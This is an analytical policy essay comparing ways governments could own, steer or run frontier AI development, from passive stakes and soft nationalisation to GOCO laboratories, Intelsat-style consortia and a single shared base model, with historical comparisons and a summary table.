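Suppose the government owns 5% of a company worth $1.5 trillion, and a safety agency is considering whether to delay the company's next model by two months. If the delay lowers the company's value by 4%, the public stake loses $3 billion. A 50% stake would lose $30 billion. The agency's staff might ignore the loss, but the president and the Treasury would notice it, and households waiting for a dividend might too.

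The government would also have a reason to favour companies it partly owned over their rivals. David Plotinsky, who once ran the Justice Department's reviews of foreign investment, told S&P Global that it is not normal for the government to get shares in companies it reviews. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, compared the government to a referee with a stake in the teams. If the government owned 5% of every leading developer, as Altman suggested, it would have little reason to favour one over another, but a good reason to protect them all from newcomers and free open-weight models.

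The government can have this conflict of interest without owning shares. In 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from chips sold to China, according to Fortune (2025). The government also decides whether those sales endanger national security, and it now earns money from the sales it allows.

A government stake in one company creates a stronger conflict of interest than the 21% US tax on corporate profits, though the tax arguably creates one too, since the government gains whenever an AI company does well. The tax also applies to rivals, and officials seldom think about it when they review a particular product, whereas anyone can look up the price of a stake every day. Nvidia presents a further problem because Trump personally owns tens of millions of dollars' worth of its shares. The White House says that outside institutions manage his investments independently.

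Foreign customers may also object. When Intel sold the US government a stake in the company, it warned investors that this might expose it to new restrictions abroad, where it made 76% of its sales (Dunshee, 2025, *Congrats, You've Got a Powerful New Shareholder*). A European hospital might be reluctant to send medical records to an AI company partly owned by the US government.

An independent fund without votes would reduce the conflict, especially if its managers could not discuss individual companies with regulators. Norway's state fund also limits itself to 10% of any company. But a fund without votes would not give the public the control Sanders wants. If the aim is only to share the profits, a tax is simpler. Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed a levy on AI companies to support displaced workers, which would raise money without making the government a shareholder.

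The existing stakes have few of these protections. The Trump administration has taken most of the stakes without asking Congress. Mint quotes an analyst who sees many dealmakers but no chief investment officer. DeHaven expects the new Congress to investigate.

### Procurement, emergency powers and security rules

The research group Convergence Analysis predicted in 2024 that the US government was more likely to add controls over AI companies step by step than to take them over. The Cairo Review also expects this approach, known as soft nationalisation, and the events of 2026 mostly fit it. Funding and ownership stay private, while the government gains more say over release decisions and some control over hosting and who may use the service.

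Procurement is the mildest tool. A government can offer a large contract on condition that the supplier accepts certain security measures or uses. This works only if the company wants the money, and a company can refuse, as Anthropic did.

Emergency powers are harder to refuse. The Defense Production Act lets the president make a company put government orders ahead of its other customers. It is much less clear whether he could also make the company retrain a model to remove limits it considers essential, because that would mean creating a product the company does not sell. Seizure has limits too. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from taking over the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised it.

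Security rules can affect a company's daily work more than either of these. If researchers needed a clearance to work on frontier models, officials could decide whom a company hired, and foreign researchers might have to leave, even though the company would still own its weights.

Under soft nationalisation, a developer keeps its profits and so has a reason to cut costs. But it has less reason to invest in a model that officials may hold back, and more reason to please them. The arrangement also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. If an official calls a chief executive and the company then delays or releases a model, each can later say the other made the decision.

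A law could make the same control explicit. Sanders and two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, are promoting a bill that would require a permit for work on "advanced" AI. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that a new department would get complete access to companies' data centres and systems, and that the worst offenders could face 20 years in prison. Private shareholders would still own their companies but might have little left to decide. The department's secretary would define "advanced", which gives one official a lot of discretion, but companies would at least know whom to challenge.

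### How China steers private laboratories

The Chinese state has considerable control over AI companies it does not run, such as DeepSeek, which is private, and Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York and Hong Kong. A company has to pass a security assessment and register its model before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. In September 2025 the internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips, which pushed them towards Chinese suppliers.

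The Chinese state also uses something like golden shares. In 2021 a state-backed firm bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and got one of the subsidiary's three board seats. The firm almost certainly bought the stake for the board seat rather than the profits.

The Chinese state controls what AI models may say, yet Chinese developers compete fiercely and have produced some of the best open-weight models. Such control is therefore compatible with fast progress. Restrictions on which chips companies may buy are probably more damaging, since Chinese chips have mostly been less capable than Nvidia's.

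The larger difference from the United States is what a company can do when it disagrees with the government. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, days after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in a speech. Ant did not sue, whereas Anthropic sued the Pentagon and won one of its two cases. American soft nationalisation would look much more like China's if companies stopped suing for fear of losing contracts or chips.

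### A public option beside regulated companies

Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal of Vanderbilt University proposed a different combination in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024). The government would build its own AI and regulate private providers somewhat like utilities. The state would take on six of the seven functions, but only for its own provider, and the seventh, oversight, should belong to someone else. Utility rules could require the private companies to serve customers on equal terms and stop a cloud provider from favouring its own AI products over those of developers who rent its machines.

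A public option mainly affects prices. Suppose a company charges $10 for a task that costs it $4, and the government offers a weaker service for $5. If customers value the company's better quality at $2, the company can charge no more than $7. If they value it at $8, the company can keep charging $10. The Swiss model Apertus would put pressure on the price of translation, but much less on the price of difficult programming.

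It would do less for safety, since a cheaper rival gives a company no reason to guard its weights better. It would help indirectly, because a government with its own developers would have people who could tell whether a company's safety claims were plausible. The government would also have an alternative after a dispute like the one over Claude.

This form depends on steady funding. The tax authority's Direct File worked, but the next administration closed it. A heavily subsidised service could also drive out small private rivals while barely affecting the large ones. The government would be regulating its own competitors, a conflict of interest similar to that of a regulator that owns shares in the companies it regulates.

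### Public laboratories and computing utilities

If OpenAI and Anthropic failed financially, Schneier and Sanders's plan would go further than a public option by moving nearly all the companies' functions to different public bodies. A national laboratory under Congress would develop the models, and local or regional utilities would host them.

The laboratory's managers would no longer gain from an early launch, so they would have one less reason to skip tests. They would also lose the reward for making a popular product. A national laboratory can spend years on one scientific question, but AI products change every few weeks in response to complaints. Congress is not used to overseeing anything that changes so quickly.

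A utility has different incentives because regulators usually let it earn a set return on what it has invested. At a return of 9%, a utility with $10 billion of chips would earn $900 million a year, so it could raise its profit by buying more chips than its customers needed. Electricity companies have the same incentive, but power lines last for decades, while AI chips may be out of date in five years. Recovering the cost of the chips over five years would add $2 billion a year to customers' bills. If a town owned the data centre and customers left for a newer one elsewhere, the town would lose money.

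The plan has two attractions. The public would buy the data centres after a collapse, when they might be cheap, and universities and small companies could then rent them on the same terms as anyone else. But it is not clear who would be responsible if the weights were stolen, because the laboratory would understand the model best while the utility would control the building.

### A state laboratory with a contractor's staff

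In a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) AI laboratory, the state would keep ownership, host the models and decide whether to release them. A university or company would hire the researchers and train the models for a fee. This avoids civil-service pay scales and lets the government change the operator without closing the laboratory.

Such a change happened at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The University of California ran it for more than sixty years. After a series of security and safety failures, the government opened the contract to competition, and in 2006 a partnership between the university and several engineering firms took over. Most of the scientists stayed, and the maximum yearly fee for running the laboratory rose from less than $10 million to more than $70 million.

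The larger fee did not prevent accidents. In 2014 a drum of waste that Los Alamos had packed wrongly burst in an underground store, which had to close for almost three years. The government cut the partnership's fee for that year by about 90% and replaced the partnership in 2018. The government could punish the operator quite severely without stopping the laboratory's work, which would be difficult with a private AI company that owned its weights.

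In Hart and colleagues' terms, an operator that is easy to replace has less reason to invest in new ideas. A contractor might also have conflicts of interest. If OpenAI ran the state's laboratory, it could learn from the work there while keeping its best researchers on its own products. A university would have fewer conflicts but no experience of training models at this scale. Hanford polluted its surroundings even though its contractor had almost no profit motive, so whoever won the contract, the laboratory would need a regulator outside the department that set its deadlines.

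### Projects shared between countries

Several allied governments could share a project with companies. The governments would supply sites, electricity, security and some of the money, and the companies would supply researchers and existing models. The F-35 fighter programme has a similar structure. The United States leads it, Lockheed Martin builds the aircraft, and partner countries pay part of the development cost and get some of the manufacturing work. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey, one of the original partners, for buying a Russian air defence system. A junior partner in an AI project could likewise lose access to a service it had helped to pay for.

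A consortium like Intelsat would give the partners votes as well as contracts. Their influence would depend on the voting rules. Suppose the United States pays 60% of the cost, Japan and Britain 10% each, Germany 8%, and the Netherlands and South Korea 6% each. The table compares a simple majority with versions of two Intelsat rules. The early rule required the largest member to win another 12.5 points from its partners, and the later one capped any member's vote at 40%. Under the cap, the 20 points the United States loses go to the partners in proportion to their payments.

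| Rule for starting a training run | Can the US start one alone? | Can the partners start one without the US? | Which partners can stop the US? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes match payments, simple majority | Yes | No | None, even together |
| The US also needs 12.5 points from partners | No | No | Japan, Britain and Germany together |
| US votes capped at 40%, simple majority | No | Yes, if those three and one more agree | Those three and one more |

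The partners would find it harder to stop the United States under the cap than under the 12.5-point rule, even though the cap looks more generous to them. The cap also lets the partners start a run that the United States considers dangerous.

The default when neither side wins a vote is just as important. If every training run needs approval, a worried minority can prevent it, but if a run continues until the members vote to end it, the 12.5-point rule would let the United States keep it going alone. A project whose members cared most about safety should make permission expire, so that its managers have to ask again.

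Votes also matter less if one country hosts all the data centres. If they were all in Texas, the United States could ignore a vote and keep the weights. The partners could ask for some of the data centres to be on their own territory. They also have some leverage outside the project, because a Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory those chips use.

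The case for sharing is that an AI disaster would harm people in many countries, most of whom have no vote in American elections and no shares in American companies. A joint project would give some of their governments a say and end racing among the members. But decisions would take longer, and more people would know its secrets. For example, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium together through a company, Urenco. A. Q. Khan, an engineer at one of its Dutch subcontractors, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them to build nuclear weapons.

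Urenco still operates and has supplied fuel to reactors for decades, so a leak doesn't necessarily destroy a joint project. But Pakistan needed years to turn stolen drawings into a bomb, whereas someone who stole an AI model's weights could use them almost immediately. An allied project would also exclude China and might lead the Chinese government to race harder.

### One base model, many services

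A narrower plan would centralise only pre-training. One closely monitored body would train a base model, and rival companies would refine it and build services on it. Davidson and Hadshar would still call this centralised development. The state would take over or supervise pre-training, the hosting of the base model and the decision to release it to companies. Delivery and most post-training could stay private and privately funded.

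If only one organisation pre-trained large models, companies could no longer get ahead by rushing a larger pre-training run. They would compete on usefulness and price instead, where competition works best. Inspectors could concentrate on that one organisation. The government would have to ban everyone else from pre-training large models and monitor the world's chips closely enough to enforce the ban.

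The plan has weakened as post-training has become more important. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of what recent models can do in mathematics and coding, so companies could race on post-training. A hidden flaw or secret loyalty in the base model would also affect every service built on it. If the central body gave each company a copy of the weights, thieves would have several targets again. It could keep the weights and let companies refine the model on its own machines, but then it would see all their methods, and the companies would have to trust it not to share them.

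Britain tried a similar division on its railways in the 1990s, when it gave the track to one private company, Railtrack, and the trains to many others. In October 2000 a cracked rail broke under an express train at Hatfield, killing four people. Railtrack had known about the cracks but had left maintenance to contractors and did not understand the condition of its track well enough. A non-profit company replaced Railtrack in 2002, and the government has since decided to reunite track and trains. With AI, a harmful answer could come from the base model, the company's changes to it or the way the two interact. The base developer and the company would each have a reason to blame the other, so the law would have to specify in advance who pays.

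### The forms compared

Regulators and courts could oversee any of these forms from outside, so the table leaves general oversight out of the functions that move.

| Form | Functions that move to the state | Incentive that changes | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive stake | A share of ownership, without control | The state gains from company profits | The regulator may protect its investment |
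| Golden share | Part of the release decision | Managers must expect a veto | It can block a safety pause as well as a launch |
| 50% voting stake | Half of ownership, a veto over major decisions | Private owners keep half the profit | Deadlock, and pressure to pay dividends |
| Soft nationalisation | Much of the release decision, some hosting and delivery | Pleasing officials becomes more valuable | Nobody is clearly responsible |
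| Public option with utility rules | Funding to release, for one provider | Companies face a price ceiling | The public model falls too far behind |
| Laboratory and computing utilities | Nearly all, divided between public bodies | No reward for an early launch | Slow products, and too many ageing chips |
| GOCO laboratory | Funding, ownership, hosting, release | The operator works for a fee and can lose the contract | Conflicts of interest, and deadlines set by the owner |
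| Allied partnership | Part of funding and hosting, a share in release | Members race each other less | The leading country can exclude a partner |
| Intelsat-style consortium | Funding, ownership and release, shared by vote | No member gains by racing another | The host country can ignore the votes |
| Shared base model | Pre-training, base hosting and base release | Companies compete on services | Racing moves to post-training |
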